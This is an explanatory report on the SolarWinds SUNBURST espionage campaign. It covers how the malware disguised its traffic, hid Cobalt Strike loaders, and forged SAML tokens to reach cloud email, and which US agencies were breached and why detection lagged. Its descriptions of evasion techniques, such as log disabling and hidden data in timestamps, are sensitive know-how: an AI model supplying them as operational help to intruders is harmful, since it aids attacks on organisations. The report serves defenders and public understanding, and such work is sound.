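Once SUNBURST had the name of a command-and-control server, it contacted the server over HTTP or HTTPS, the protocols that web browsers use. This channel could carry much more data than DNS. Through it, the attackers could list, write and delete files, start and stop programs, change Windows settings, collect information about the machine and restart it.

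SUNBURST disguised this traffic as that of the Orion Improvement Program. It collected instructions by requesting files with names built from real Orion terms, such as "Orion.Wireless.UI-3.1.0.xml". The server returned what looked like a harmless technical file about software components. Such files normally contain long identification codes made of digits and the letters a to f, and the attackers hid their instructions in these codes. SUNBURST extracted the codes, joined them, then decrypted and decompressed the result. The first character of the result was a command number, and the rest gave details such as which file to open.

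SUNBURST also disguised its answers. A later post in Symantec's *SolarWinds* series shows that the malware split answers of up to 10,000 bytes into pieces, placed them in the message fields of a fake Orion event report, and added other entries containing only random data. One binary digit in each entry's timestamp marked whether the entry was real, so the attackers could discard the rest. An analyst without a copy of the malware would have struggled to tell the entries apart. SUNBURST sent longer answers without the fake report, to web addresses resembling those of files that browsers use to check security certificates.

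SUNBURST disguised its traffic as Orion reports but sent it to domains such as deftsecurity.com, whereas genuine reports went to SolarWinds. The contents would have looked genuine at a glance, but the destinations would have looked wrong to someone who knew which servers Orion was supposed to contact.

### The hand-over to second-stage malware

The attackers mostly used SUNBURST to explore a machine and install a more capable tool, usually Cobalt Strike. Security teams use this commercial toolkit to run practice attacks on their own networks, and real attackers often use it too. It let the SolarWinds attackers control a machine and move on to others.

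The attackers hid Cobalt Strike inside loaders, small programs that unpack another program and run it in memory, where antivirus software that only scans files on disk will not find it. FireEye found a loader it had never seen before and named it TEARDROP. Symantec later found a similar one, Raindrop, which the attackers had built from the source code of 7-Zip, a popular file-compression program.

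If SUNBURST had started the loader directly, security software would have recorded Orion as the program responsible, and anyone who caught Cobalt Strike could have followed the trail back. In January 2021, Microsoft described how the attackers avoided this, based on a handful of machines where it could see the whole sequence:

1. SUNBURST wrote two files to the disk, a loader and a short script, with names that blended in with what was already there.
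2. It changed a Windows setting intended for software testing, so that the next time Windows started a common system program called dllhost.exe, it would run the script.
3. The attackers waited for this to happen, as it does from time to time on a normal machine.
4. The script started the loader, which ran Cobalt Strike.
5. The script then removed the changed setting.

As a result, the records showed Windows starting the script and the script starting the loader, with no link to Orion. Microsoft concluded that the attackers considered SUNBURST too valuable to lose and accepted that defenders might find Cobalt Strike, as long as this did not expose the backdoor.

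The security company Palo Alto Networks blocked an attempt to download Cobalt Strike onto one of its SolarWinds servers, according to a statement by its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, quoted in *Robust Indicators of Compromise for SUNBURST* (Hjelmvik, 2021). "We thought this was an isolated incident," he wrote. The company learned the real cause only when the Orion backdoor became public in December. In this one case, as the attackers would have hoped, stopping the second-stage malware did not expose the SUNBURST backdoor on the same server.

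The attackers also took care to keep one infected machine from exposing another. Microsoft found that they gave each machine's loader its own file name and folder, and that no two copies of Cobalt Strike it examined used the same command-and-control domain. Defenders who found one copy could not rely on searching the rest of the network for the same file or domain, and warning other victims about them would have been little help. Microsoft called this an "incredible effort" that it did not normally see from other attackers.

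In the July case that Symantec studied, the attackers moved beyond the computers running Orion in less than two weeks. The Orion update installed SUNBURST on two computers. A day later, TEARDROP appeared on one of them, along with a tool for extracting passwords from Orion's database. Eleven days later, the attackers installed Raindrop on a third computer, which ran software for managing other machines across the organisation. Symantec had seen no earlier malicious activity on that computer and did not see SUNBURST deliver Raindrop directly. By then the attackers no longer needed the backdoor, and FireEye found that they routinely removed such tools once they could log in with legitimate accounts.

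## How did the attackers get from Orion servers to agency email?

Most of the email that the SVR wanted was outside the networks where Orion ran, because many agencies and companies had moved their email to Office 365, which Microsoft runs on its own servers. The attackers therefore had to get from a machine on the victim's premises into accounts in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft found that they usually started from the Orion server, gained access to accounts with more and more rights, took over the system that handles logins for the whole organisation, and used that system to enter the cloud. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* (2021) that for many victims the attackers' main aim seemed to be to obtain sensitive but unclassified communications.

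### Moving with stolen logins

An Orion server held passwords for some of the systems it monitored, and the attackers could start with those. Windows also keeps some login secrets in memory while a person is logged in. An intruder with administrator rights on one machine can often collect the login of someone who has used it, try that login on the next machine, and repeat. Microsoft found that the attackers continued until they had an account with broad rights over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records an organisation's users, computers and permissions.

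According to FireEye, the attackers preferred stolen logins to malware wherever they had the choice. A stolen login leaves no malicious file for antivirus software to find, and its use appears in the records only as an employee connecting to a server. The attackers also always used different logins to enter a network from outside and to move around inside it, so a defender who grew suspicious of a remote login and looked up that account's other activity would have found little.

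The attackers rented servers in the victim's own country and connected from there, since a login to a US agency from a US address attracts less attention than one from Russia. They named these servers after real computers on the victim's network, so the names would look familiar in login records. FireEye noticed that the servers showed these names to anyone who scanned the internet, so an organisation could look for them by searching scan data for its own computer names at addresses it did not own.

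When the attackers needed a tool, they often replaced a legitimate program with their own, ran it, and put the original back. SUNSPOT had done much the same with a source file on SolarWinds' build server. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) describes other changes that lasted only as long as the attackers needed them:

- They turned off a machine's event logging before a busy period of work and turned it on again afterwards.
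- Before searches that would have sent out a burst of network requests, they added firewall rules to block some of the traffic, and later deleted the rules.
- They shut down security services on a machine before moving to it. Once there, they restarted the services on the machine they had left.

A gap in a log is itself a clue, but only to someone who checks for missing entries.

CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the agency's main technical alert on the campaign, suggested looking for accounts doing things their users would not normally do. Someone in human resources, for example, would rarely need to open a database of cyber threats. The alert also recommended searching for "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two places too far apart for a person to have traveled between them in the time between logins. The attackers made this search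 less likely to catch them by using IP addresses in the victim's country, but it could still work because an employee cannot be in Washington and then in California an hour later. Employees who use VPNs can also cause false alarms.

### How single sign-on works

Large organisations do not want staff to keep a separate password for every service. With single sign-on, an employee logs in once, to a server that the organisation runs, and that server vouches for the employee to everything else. Many organisations used a Microsoft product called Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) for this. It vouches for people by issuing SAML tokens, signed digital statements that it has verified a user's identity. A normal login to cloud email works roughly like this:

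1. An employee tries to open her email, and Microsoft's cloud sends her browser to her employer's sign-on server.
2. The sign-on server checks her password and, if the employer requires it, a second factor such as a smart card or a code sent to her phone.
3. The server writes a token stating who she is and how long the token is valid, and signs it with a secret key.
4. Her browser passes the token to the cloud, which checks the signature with the matching public key and lets her in.

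The cloud relies on the signature as evidence that the sign-on server has checked the password and second factor, rather than checking them itself. This lets the employer enforce one set of rules for every service and close a departing employee's access in one place. But it also lets anyone with a copy of the signing key write a token for any user that the cloud will accept.

### What the stolen key made possible

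With administrator rights over the network, the attackers could copy the signing key from the sign-on server. They then signed their own tokens with it and presented them to Microsoft's cloud. This let them pose as the head of the organisation or the administrator of its cloud accounts without knowing that person's password. A second factor did not stop them, because the sign-on server checks it in step 2, which the attackers skipped.

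ProPublica compares the key to a landlord's master key. A burglar who copies it and puts the original back can open every apartment, and nobody notices anything missing. The security company CyberArk described the technique in 2017 and named it "Golden SAML".

Forged tokens had valid signatures, as the backdoored Orion updates did. But this time the attackers had the signing key itself, so they could sign any token they wanted for as long as the cloud trusted that key.

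Microsoft and CISA also reported cases in which the attackers abused this arrangement by changing the list of sign-on servers that a victim's cloud trusted, so that the cloud would accept tokens from a server outside the victim's control. In an earlier intrusion, which Volexity attributed to the same group, the attackers stole a secret key belonging to Duo, a product that checks second factors, and used it to make the victim's email system treat them as having already passed the check.

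Once inside the cloud, the attackers often switched from impersonating users to using programs that organisations had given standing permission to read mailboxes, for example to archive messages. They added their own login details to these programs and collected email through them. CISA found that this left little evidence, partly because some of the cheaper Microsoft 365 licences did not record that kind of access.

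Defenders still had ways to detect forged tokens. CISA noted that most organisations issue tokens valid for one hour, so one valid for a day might be suspicious. A forged token would also lack the matching login that a genuine token should have on the sign-on server. To find the mismatch, a defender had to compare records from the organisation's own server with records from Microsoft's cloud.

It is unclear how often the attackers forged tokens. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) that they had done so in only 15% of the cases the company had identified. Microsoft had notified 60 customers by then, so this would be about nine. In the rest, the attackers obtained Office 365 logins from the victim's network by other means. Smith had a reason to play down a technique that exploited a Microsoft product, but no one else had comparable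 data. Microsoft could see only traffic between victims and its own cloud, and Smith acknowledged that there were certainly other victims.

### Why removing Orion did not evict them

CISA's December 2020 order for agencies to disconnect Orion closed the attackers' original way into their networks. It did not revoke a signing key the attackers had already copied or the logins they had stolen, or undo their changes to cloud programs. Changing a user's password would not have blocked a forged token in that user's name, because the token did not depend on the password.

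CISA therefore advised any organisation that found forged tokens to treat its whole login system as untrustworthy. Fixing individual machines or accounts would probably leave the attackers in place. In *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), a one-page briefing for senior managers, CISA warned that the attackers had created backdoors so they could return.

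The full procedure came in CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), dated 14 May, five months after the discovery. It required badly affected agencies to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days and then complete a list of steps in a fixed order. Besides rebuilding machines and changing passwords, they had to reset a master secret that Active Directory uses to protect its internal login tickets, because an intruder with that secret can forge those too. They had to reset it twice because Windows still accepts the previous version after one reset.

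The attackers had also targeted the mailboxes of IT staff and the people responding to the intrusion, so the SVR might read any plans an agency discussed by email. CISA told agencies to plan the eviction on systems the attackers had not compromised.

The attackers varied their files and servers, which also made the clean-up harder. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Senator Marco Rubio said there was "no template" for the clean-up of the kind that often exists after an ordinary malware infection.

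### Ways in that did not need Orion

The attackers also entered networks that had no Orion backdoor, using methods that required less skill than building SUNSPOT. CISA's investigators found that the attackers had entered some networks by guessing passwords or by "password spraying", which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts to avoid the lockouts that follow repeated failures on a single account. In other cases, the attackers got in through poorly protected administrator logins that worked from the internet.

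The attackers also went through other suppliers. In a January 2021 post quoted in Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Goes Deep on 'Solorigate' Secondary Attack Methods*, Microsoft's director of identity security, Alex Weinert, listed compromised vendor accounts alongside compromised vendor software and user accounts. Many organisations buy Microsoft's cloud services through a reseller, which may keep an administrator account in the customer's cloud to manage licences and fix problems. An intruder who takes over that account can reach the customer's cloud without entering the customer's own network. This is also a supply-chain attack, though it needs no malicious software. In its eviction guidance, CISA told agencies to review any outside provider with this kind of access.

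In December 2020 CrowdStrike, the security company that analysed SUNSPOT, disclosed an attack of this kind on itself. Several months earlier, someone had used a Microsoft reseller's account to try to read CrowdStrike's email. The attempt failed because the company did not use Office 365 for email. Press reports linked it to suspected Russian hackers.

Smith estimated that the attackers might have used up to a dozen ways of getting into networks over the previous year. Wales told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview published at the end of January 2021, that about 30% of the victims, in both government and the private sector, had no direct connection to SolarWinds. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) and Axios' *The long tail of the SolarWinds breach* (2021) took the number from that interview, so they do not confirm it independently. A CISA spokesperson separately told SecurityWeek that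 "significant numbers" of victims had no such connection. Wales concluded that people should not think of the intrusions as "the SolarWinds campaign", according to Gizmodo's *30% of ‘SolarWinds’ Hacking Victims Did Not Actually Use SolarWinds Software*.

The 30% is a rough estimate. When a victim didn't have the backdoor, investigators had to recognise the attackers' methods, such as how they abused SAML tokens, to link the intrusion to the SVR, and another group could have used similar methods. A victim with "no direct connection" could also have had an indirect one, for instance if the attackers reached it through a supplier that ran Orion. Still, if 30% of the roughly 109 victims in the White House's February count had no link to SolarWinds, about 76 did, which is reasonably consistent with SolarWinds' own estimate of fewer than 100.

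Wales told the Senate in March that the attackers had compromised some victims' Office 365 accounts before SolarWinds shipped the backdoor, though investigators did not know how. The SVR was therefore already reading some organisations' cloud data when the backdoor gave it a way to reach many more.

### Was Microsoft partly responsible?

Microsoft made the sign-on server whose keys the attackers stole, and critics argue the company knew about the danger for years. In June 2024, ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist who had found the weakness after investigating a 2016 breach at a large US technology company. The intruders in that breach got into the cloud and left almost no trace.

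Harris reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides what flaws the company needs to fix. The centre declined to act because an attacker would first have to control a server on the customer's premises, and its staff regarded that as the boundary Microsoft had to defend. Harris disagreed because Microsoft was telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data, even though for anyone using AD FS, the cloud was only as secure as the customer's own sign-on server.

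As a stopgap, Harris wanted Microsoft to advise customers to turn off "seamless" single sign-on, which let staff log in once for both office systems and the cloud. By his account, a product manager objected that a public warning would alert hackers. Turning it off would also have stopped federal employees from logging in to cloud services with the smart cards they were required to use. Harris recalled the manager adding that this could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge Pentagon contract, and calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

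Harris raised the matter again after CyberArk published its description in 2017, and once more in 2018, when he and a colleague realised that a forged token would also bypass second-factor authentication. Researchers from Mandiant demonstrated an attack on AD FS at a conference in March 2019 and released their tools. Harris left in August 2020, four months before the SolarWinds intrusion became public.

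Parts of this account have good support. Former colleagues remembered Harris's complaints, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned the force, which turned the feature off. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. The business motives are harder to establish because the evidence for them is Harris's memory of private conversations, and the managers involved did not comment. Harris had also gone to work for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft.

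Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment of the issue had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". The company also denied that the SAML standard had any "inherent vulnerabilities", according to SC Media's *Vulnerability in SolarWinds hack dismissed by Microsoft*. Smith appeared before a House committee on the day ProPublica's story came out. CyberScoop reported that he had not yet read it and that he called the SAML problem industry-wide.

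Some evidence supports the "industry consensus". A CyberArk researcher told ProPublica that when the firm shared its finding with about ten security researchers from various companies, they asked what the big deal was. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, later blamed "systemic weaknesses" in Windows authentication. Senator Ron Wyden asked him what his company had done before December 2020 to press Microsoft for a fix. Kurtz replied in *Questions for the Record* (2021) that the industry had known of the technique since at least 2017, but he did not describe any such effort.

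Microsoft also has a point about the standard, since any single sign-on system fails if someone steals the key it uses to certify users' identities, and AD FS worked as designed. But this does not explain why Microsoft did not warn customers. In a letter about a later breach of Microsoft's cloud, Wyden accused the company of staying silent and then blaming customers for not keeping their keys in a hardware vault, a device that signs tokens without letting anyone copy the key. Customers who did not know that thieves could copy the key undetected had little reason to buy one. ProPublica reported that after the SolarWinds intrusion, Microsoft itself advised customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

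A warning would probably have protected some victims, but it would not have stopped the campaign. If Smith's 15% is about right, the attackers usually got into Office 365 without forging tokens, and administrator rights over a network gave them plenty of other ways in. Smith told the Senate that most of the affected agencies had not consistently used multifactor authentication or limited what each account could do. Multifactor authentication would not have stopped a forged token, but it would have made stolen and guessed passwords less useful. The 15% may understate how much the technique mattered to the SVR, because those few victims included the US Treasury, according to Wyden's staff (Reuters, 2021).

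## Which agencies were breached, and what was taken?

In February 2021, Anne Neuberger put the SVR's victims at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, but she did not name the agencies. The public list therefore comes from individual agencies, members of Congress and journalists. The evidence is strong for Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security, and much weaker for some of the others.

### Who counted as a victim

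The January 2021 tally by CISA and its partners excluded agencies that had only installed the tainted update, and the White House's count of nine agencies probably excludes them too. A senior official was still using that count on 12 March, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration’s Response* (2021).

Press reports have named more than nine agencies. Besides those in the table, they have listed the Departments of Labor and Agriculture and the National Institutes of Health. Some of these agencies may have installed the update without the attackers ever exploiting it, but outsiders cannot tell which.

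| Body | What the public evidence shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Access to email at 27 prosecutors' offices | The department |
| Treasury | Access to dozens of email accounts and to systems in the division where top officials work | Treasury staff, through a senator |
| Homeland Security | Access to the acting secretary's email | Unnamed officials; the department confirmed only that the attackers targeted a few accounts |
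| Energy | Malware on business networks; theft of top officials' schedules | The department for the malware, a former official for the schedules |
| Commerce | Access to staff email | Press reports |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Some effect, details unknown | A former official |
| State | A breach, details unknown | Press reports |
| Defense | A possible breach, details unknown | Press reports |
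| Federal courts | Use of Orion; a separate breach with a disputed link to the SVR | The courts, members of Congress and the press |

People familiar with the investigation told Fortune (2020) that the attackers also breached at least three US states. Neuberger told reporters at the White House that many of the breached companies were technology firms, and that the attackers could use those firms' products to break into more networks.

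### Justice

On 6 January 2021 the Department of Justice announced that the attackers may have accessed around 3% of its Office 365 mailboxes. The department employs more than 100,000 people, so this was probably over 3,000 mailboxes.

The attackers hit some prosecutors' offices harder than the department-wide percentage suggests. At the end of July 2021, the Department of Justice listed 27 US Attorneys' offices where the attackers had accessed at least one employee's email. These are regional offices of federal prosecutors, although some headlines, such as *DOJ says SolarWinds hack impacted 27 state attorneys’ offices* (Dissent, 2021), made them sound like state bodies. In the four offices that cover New York, the attackers accessed the accounts of at least 80% of staff. One of them, the Southern District in Manhattan, handles many of the country's biggest financial-crime and national security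 cases.

Justice decided to respond as if the attackers had obtained every email and attachment in those accounts. It believes they had access from about 7 May to 27 December 2020, two weeks after FireEye exposed the backdoor. The department has not said which cases the emails concerned, but prosecutors' mailboxes would probably contain discussions of unfiled charges and secretly cooperating witnesses.

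### Treasury and Homeland Security

Treasury officials briefed Senate staff in December 2020, and Senator Ron Wyden published an account the same day. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Statement Following Treasury and IRS Briefing on SolarWinds Hack*, the breach began in July, and Microsoft told Treasury that the attackers had compromised dozens of email accounts. The attackers also broke into systems in the Departmental Offices, where the department's most senior officials work. The IRS, which is part of Treasury, reported no evidence that it had been breached or that taxpayers' data had been affected.

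CBS News reported in *"Dozens" of top Treasury email accounts hacked, senator says* that the accounts belonged to senior leaders. This is plausible, but in his statement Wyden mentioned the accounts and the senior officials' division separately and did not say whose email the attackers read. At the time of the briefing, Treasury did not know exactly what the attackers had stolen.

At Homeland Security, the attackers got into an email account belonging to acting secretary Chad Wolf and accounts of staff whose job was to hunt for foreign hackers. Suderman (2021) reported this in the Associated Press investigation *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails*, based on interviews with more than a dozen anonymous current and former officials. At an earlier hearing, a congressman had hinted that the attackers had hacked a secretary's email. The department said only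 that the breach had targeted "a small number of employees' accounts".

Nobody has said publicly what was in Wolf's email. He had several accounts as secretary, and the one the attackers reached may not have held much. The threat hunters' email could have been more useful to the SVR because it might have shown how much the department knew about Russian hacking. In the days after the discovery, Wolf and other top officials switched to newly wiped phones and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

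### The nuclear weapons agency

On 17 December 2020, the Politico article *Nuclear weapons agency breached amid massive cyber onslaught* (Bertrand, 2020) reported that officials had evidence that hackers had accessed the networks of the Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons. The officials had found suspicious activity at the Sandia and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, at the office that transports nuclear materials, and at a field office in Washington state that oversees the clean-up of an old plutonium site.

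The same article reported that the department did not yet know whether the attackers had been able to access anything. "Suspicious activity" could mean as little as SUNBURST's first DNS lookups, which every working installation made.

The Department of Energy replied the same day in *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020). Its spokeswoman, Shaylyn Hynes, said that investigators had so far found the malware on "business networks only" and that it had not affected the department's essential national security functions, including the NNSA's. She also confirmed that some NNSA networks were affected, according to The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*.

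The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, because both describe malware on the NNSA's networks. Hynes said it was on the networks used for ordinary office work, and a person familiar with the matter told Fortune that the systems were unclassified.

She made the statement four days after the backdoor became public, too early for a thorough investigation, and qualified it with "at this point". Business networks can also hold valuable information. A former official later told Suderman that the attackers had obtained the private schedules of Energy officials, including the secretary, Dan Brouillette. A foreign intelligence service can use such schedules to learn whom officials are meeting and what the department is working on. But there is no public evidence that the attackers reached weapons designs or any system that controls nuclear weapons.

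Bertrand's sources believed the attackers had done more damage at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate electricity grid, than elsewhere in the Energy Department or its agencies, but did not explain how. Neil Chatterjee, a FERC commissioner, said the agency had no "conclusive evidence" that the attackers had accessed its systems or taken data (Vasquez and Sobczak, 2020, *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*).

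Bertrand suggested that the hackers may have targeted FERC to disrupt the power grid. FERC does not operate the grid, but it holds sensitive information about where an attack would do the most harm. The hackers could also have wanted that information for ordinary espionage, and no evidence made public since then indicates that they planned sabotage.

### Commerce, State and others

Commerce and Treasury were the first two departments the press named. Reports on Commerce focused on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, and said attackers had monitored its staff's email for months. An October 2021 Reuters story, carried by NDTV, still listed Commerce among the departments where the attackers had read email.

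Much less is known about the State Department. Vasquez and Sobczak listed it among the departments reportedly compromised, and it would be an obvious target for the SVR, but no public account describes which systems the attackers entered or what they took. The same list included the Defense Department. Jennifer Franks, a GAO director, told Federal News Network that Defense had not declared a major incident, though GAO had not examined its networks.

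The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told the Associated Press in February 2021 that the hack had not affected it, then said a few days later that it was still investigating. A former official told Suderman that the FAA was among the affected agencies and had struggled for weeks to work out how many of its servers ran SolarWinds software.

### The federal courts

The federal courts also used Orion, and stopped using it after CISA's warning. The U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021) also disclosed an "apparent compromise" of the courts' electronic filing system. The system holds sealed documents, which judges keep from the public, sometimes to protect an informant or an investigation. Courts began accepting the most sensitive filings on paper or on devices such as thumb drives, and storing them on stand-alone computers.

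The announcement covered both matters, but the judiciary attributed the compromise to weaknesses in the filing system and did not say that the attackers had come through Orion. The Record's *Official* dates the breach of the filing system to early 2020 and reports that Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said in 2022 that it was not part of the SolarWinds operation. SolarWinds did not send out the backdoor until late March, so if the intruders got in before then, they must have used another route.

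Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025) confused the matter again by placing the intrusion "during the SolarWinds attack", citing one unnamed person. The phrase may mean only that the two happened around the same time. Nadler spoke on the record, so his version is better evidence. It does not entirely rule out the SVR, because he also attributed the breach to three hostile foreign actors, and the SVR could have been one.

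### What the attackers were looking for

The fullest public description of the losses is the Reuters story in NDTV, which relied on unnamed people involved in the investigation. They said the attackers took information about counter-intelligence investigations, US policy on sanctioning Russians, and the country's response to COVID-19. One of them considered the exposure of counter-intelligence work against Russia the worst loss. An intelligence service that learns which of its officers or sources are under investigation can withdraw them or feed the investigators false information.

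The attackers also stole source code from Microsoft and other technology companies, and digital certificates that computers use to check whether software is authorised to run. Both could help with later attacks.

Microsoft's 2021 threat report similarly concluded that the SVR wanted material on sanctions and other Russia-related policy, and on how the United States catches Russian hackers. Microsoft's Cristin Goodwin told Reuters that the company had inferred these aims from the kinds of customers and accounts it saw the attackers target. That is weaker evidence than a record of stolen files, though ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers stole US sanctions policy data, Microsoft confirms* presented the conclusion as confirmation of a theft. People who worked on the government's investigation had more direct evidence because they could see the attackers' search terms, which included "sanctions".

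### Did the attackers reach classified systems?

No agency has reported a breach of classified systems. The Department of Justice said in January 2021 that it had "no indication" of one, and the Department of Energy made a similar statement.

The reliability of such a statement depends on whether the agency would have noticed. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) quotes officials who told GAO that some agencies had kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others had kept none. When the backdoor became public, an agency with 90 days of logs could look back only to mid-September 2020, and one with 180 days only to mid-June. The attackers had chosen most of their targets between May and July and had access to the Justice Department's email from early May, so many agencies had probably lost the records of how the spying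 began. The attackers had also switched off logging on some machines while they worked.

GAO examined reports from 24 large agencies. SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* gives the results:

- Six agencies did not collect enough data to tell what had happened on their networks.
- Eleven had networks where the attackers could have been active.
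- Only nine could say with confidence whether there had been such activity or not. (This is a separate count from the White House's nine victims.)

The figures add up to more than 24, so some agencies must fall into more than one group. For agencies without adequate records, "no indication" of a breach is little evidence that they weren't breached.

However, these figures mostly cover unclassified networks. CISA's emergency orders do not apply to national security systems, the legal category that includes classified networks, and the public has no comparable information about the logs kept on those systems.

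The better reason to think that the attackers did not breach classified systems is that SUNBURST was useless to them without an internet connection, and agencies keep classified networks separate from the internet. Someone could have carried an Orion update onto a classified network by hand, but the attackers could not have used the malware there. Stolen Office 365 logins would not have helped either, because they opened unclassified email. Bryson Bort, the founder of the security company Scythe, told Vasquez and Sobczak that a jump to classified networks was "highly unlikely". Separation can fail if, for example, someone moves an infected file across on a USB drive, but no public evidence suggests that this happened here.

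Whether the stolen material was classified is also an imperfect guide to the damage, because officials use unclassified systems to discuss much that a foreign government would like to know. The counter-intelligence and sanctions material that Reuters described seems to have come from such systems.

### Why did most agencies not call it a major incident?

Nineteen of the 24 agencies did not report the intrusion as a "major incident". US law requires agencies to notify Congress quickly of major incidents. The White House budget office defines a major incident, broadly, as either an incident likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, foreign relations or public confidence, or a large enough breach of personal data.

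According to SC Media, some of the 19 said that the event did not meet the definition. Two had determined that the attackers had compromised none of their systems or data. Sixteen gave no further explanation.

This was a reasonable reading of the rule for an agency that had installed the update but found no sign of further activity. It is harder to defend for an agency that could not tell whether there had been any. Only five of the 24 agencies declared a major incident. If the nine victims the White House counted were all among the 24 or part of them, at least four that the attackers had spied on did not declare one. The number of declarations is therefore a poor measure of how many agencies the SVR breached.

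### Why is there no full public account?

The government may not have a complete account. Evidence that someone accessed a mailbox does not show which messages they read or copied, so the Justice Department treated all the messages as exposed. Neuberger, at the White House, likewise said that any files or emails on a compromised network were "likely to be compromised". As of February 2021, she had not ruled out that the attackers had also deleted or altered data.

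It is also uncertain when the spying stopped. On the March call, the White House official said agencies were in the third week of a four-week clean-up, with independent reviewers checking that the attackers had gone. But CISA was still helping several agencies remove them in June, according to the GAO findings quoted by House Oversight Committee Democrats. In January 2022, GAO warned that the attackers might still have undiscovered access.

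Officials also chose not to publish much of what they did know. The White House sent agencies a common set of questions to assess the damage but has not released the answers. Suderman reported that the administration kept a "tight lid" on the scope of the attack while it considered how to retaliate. There is also a security reason for withholding details. The SVR knows what it took but may not know how much of the theft the Americans have detected, and a detailed list would reveal that.

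No outside body supplied the missing information. GAO reviewed how well agencies had coordinated their response, but Franks told Federal News Network that her team relied on agencies' own reports and did no forensic analysis. President Biden ordered a new review board to investigate the intrusion, but ProPublica reported that it never did. Companies were also reluctant to disclose information, and NDTV reported that the SEC opened a broad inquiry because some listed firms had been reticent.

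The courts have disclosed even less about the breach of their filing system. Senator Ron Wyden's office pointed out in *Wyden Calls For Independent Review of Federal Judicial Cybersecurity Following Massive Hack* that the judiciary has no inspector general, the internal watchdog that can investigate a federal department. In a letter to the Supreme Court five years after the breach, Wyden complained that the courts had still not revealed what happened and had refused to answer questions he sent in 2022.

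## Why did it take so long to notice?

Several organisations, including the Justice Department and two security companies, noticed strange behaviour on Orion servers months before December 2020. Each investigated it as a break-in on a single network, and none found the backdoor that connected the cases.

### How long did the attackers go undetected?

Security specialists call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. For this operation, its length depends on the starting date used. The counts in the table end on 13 December 2020, when FireEye publicly disclosed the backdoor.

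| Starting point | Date | Time to 13 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest date given for access to SolarWinds | January 2019 | About 23 months |
| Access to the development environment | 4 September 2019 | 466 days |
| First backdoored update available to customers | 26 March 2020 | 262 days |
| Attackers remove their malware from SolarWinds' build servers | 4 June 2020 | 192 days |

The first two rows measure how long SolarWinds failed to notice intruders on its network. The third measures how long the backdoor was available to customers before anyone recognised it. By the date in the last row, the attackers had stopped tampering with new builds, but for another six months nobody recognised the backdoor already on customers' servers.

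Public figures gave different estimates of how long the intrusion went unnoticed because they counted from different dates. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing in February 2021, Marco Rubio said five to six months, or perhaps closer to a year, and Dianne Feinstein said eight months. Wales (2021), in *Testimony*, dated the campaign from at least September 2019.

The attackers spent less time inside most individual victims' networks. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told the senators that the attackers had been in his company's network for a couple of months, but not every day. He said they might work for three hours, leave for a week and return for two more hours, because they had dozens of other victims. The Justice Department, which dates the attackers' access to its email from about 7 May, learned of it on 24 December, according to Fortune's *Justice Department email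 accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack* (2021). That was 231 days after the access began and 11 days after the news broke.

### What SolarWinds could not see

SolarWinds used data loss prevention software, which monitors for suspicious file transfers within or out of a network. But it ran only on computers the company managed. If the SEC is right that the attackers came in through the VPN from an unmanaged device, that device did not have the software.

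In June 2018, a network engineer at SolarWinds found a security gap in the company's VPN, and he presented it to managers that August. He warned that an intruder could upload code through the VPN and stay on the network for a long time without anyone noticing. He wrote that SolarWinds had no way to monitor which devices connected. He had already proposed giving full access only to devices that carried a certificate from the IT department. The SEC alleges that the company could have blocked other devices at little or no cost, using software it already had.

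In January 2020, when the attackers had been inside SolarWinds for about a year, a security manager sent the presentation again to Brown, the head of security, and noted that the recommendation "did not get any traction" in 2018. While the gap remained open, SolarWinds had little chance of noticing that someone was copying its source code. Closing it might still not have exposed the attackers, since an intruder with administrator rights can often avoid or switch off monitoring software.

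### A think tank's third break-in

Starting in late 2019, the security company Volexity, which called the attackers Dark Halo, investigated three of their break-ins at one US think tank. In the first, they had been inside for years before anyone found them, so going undetected for 23 months was not unusual for this group. After Volexity removed them, they came back through a flaw in the think tank's Microsoft email server. According to Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank*, the attackers' main goal was the email of specific people.

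The third break-in, in June and July 2020, came through Orion. Volexity concluded at the time that the think tank's Orion server was the likely source, SecurityWeek reported. But it did not know whether the attackers had used an unknown flaw in the program or some other method, and it decided it could not usefully report the matter to SolarWinds. Volexity's founder, Steven Adair, later said his team had suspected a bad update but thought it lacked the evidence to contact anyone, according to WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack*, an NPR investigation.

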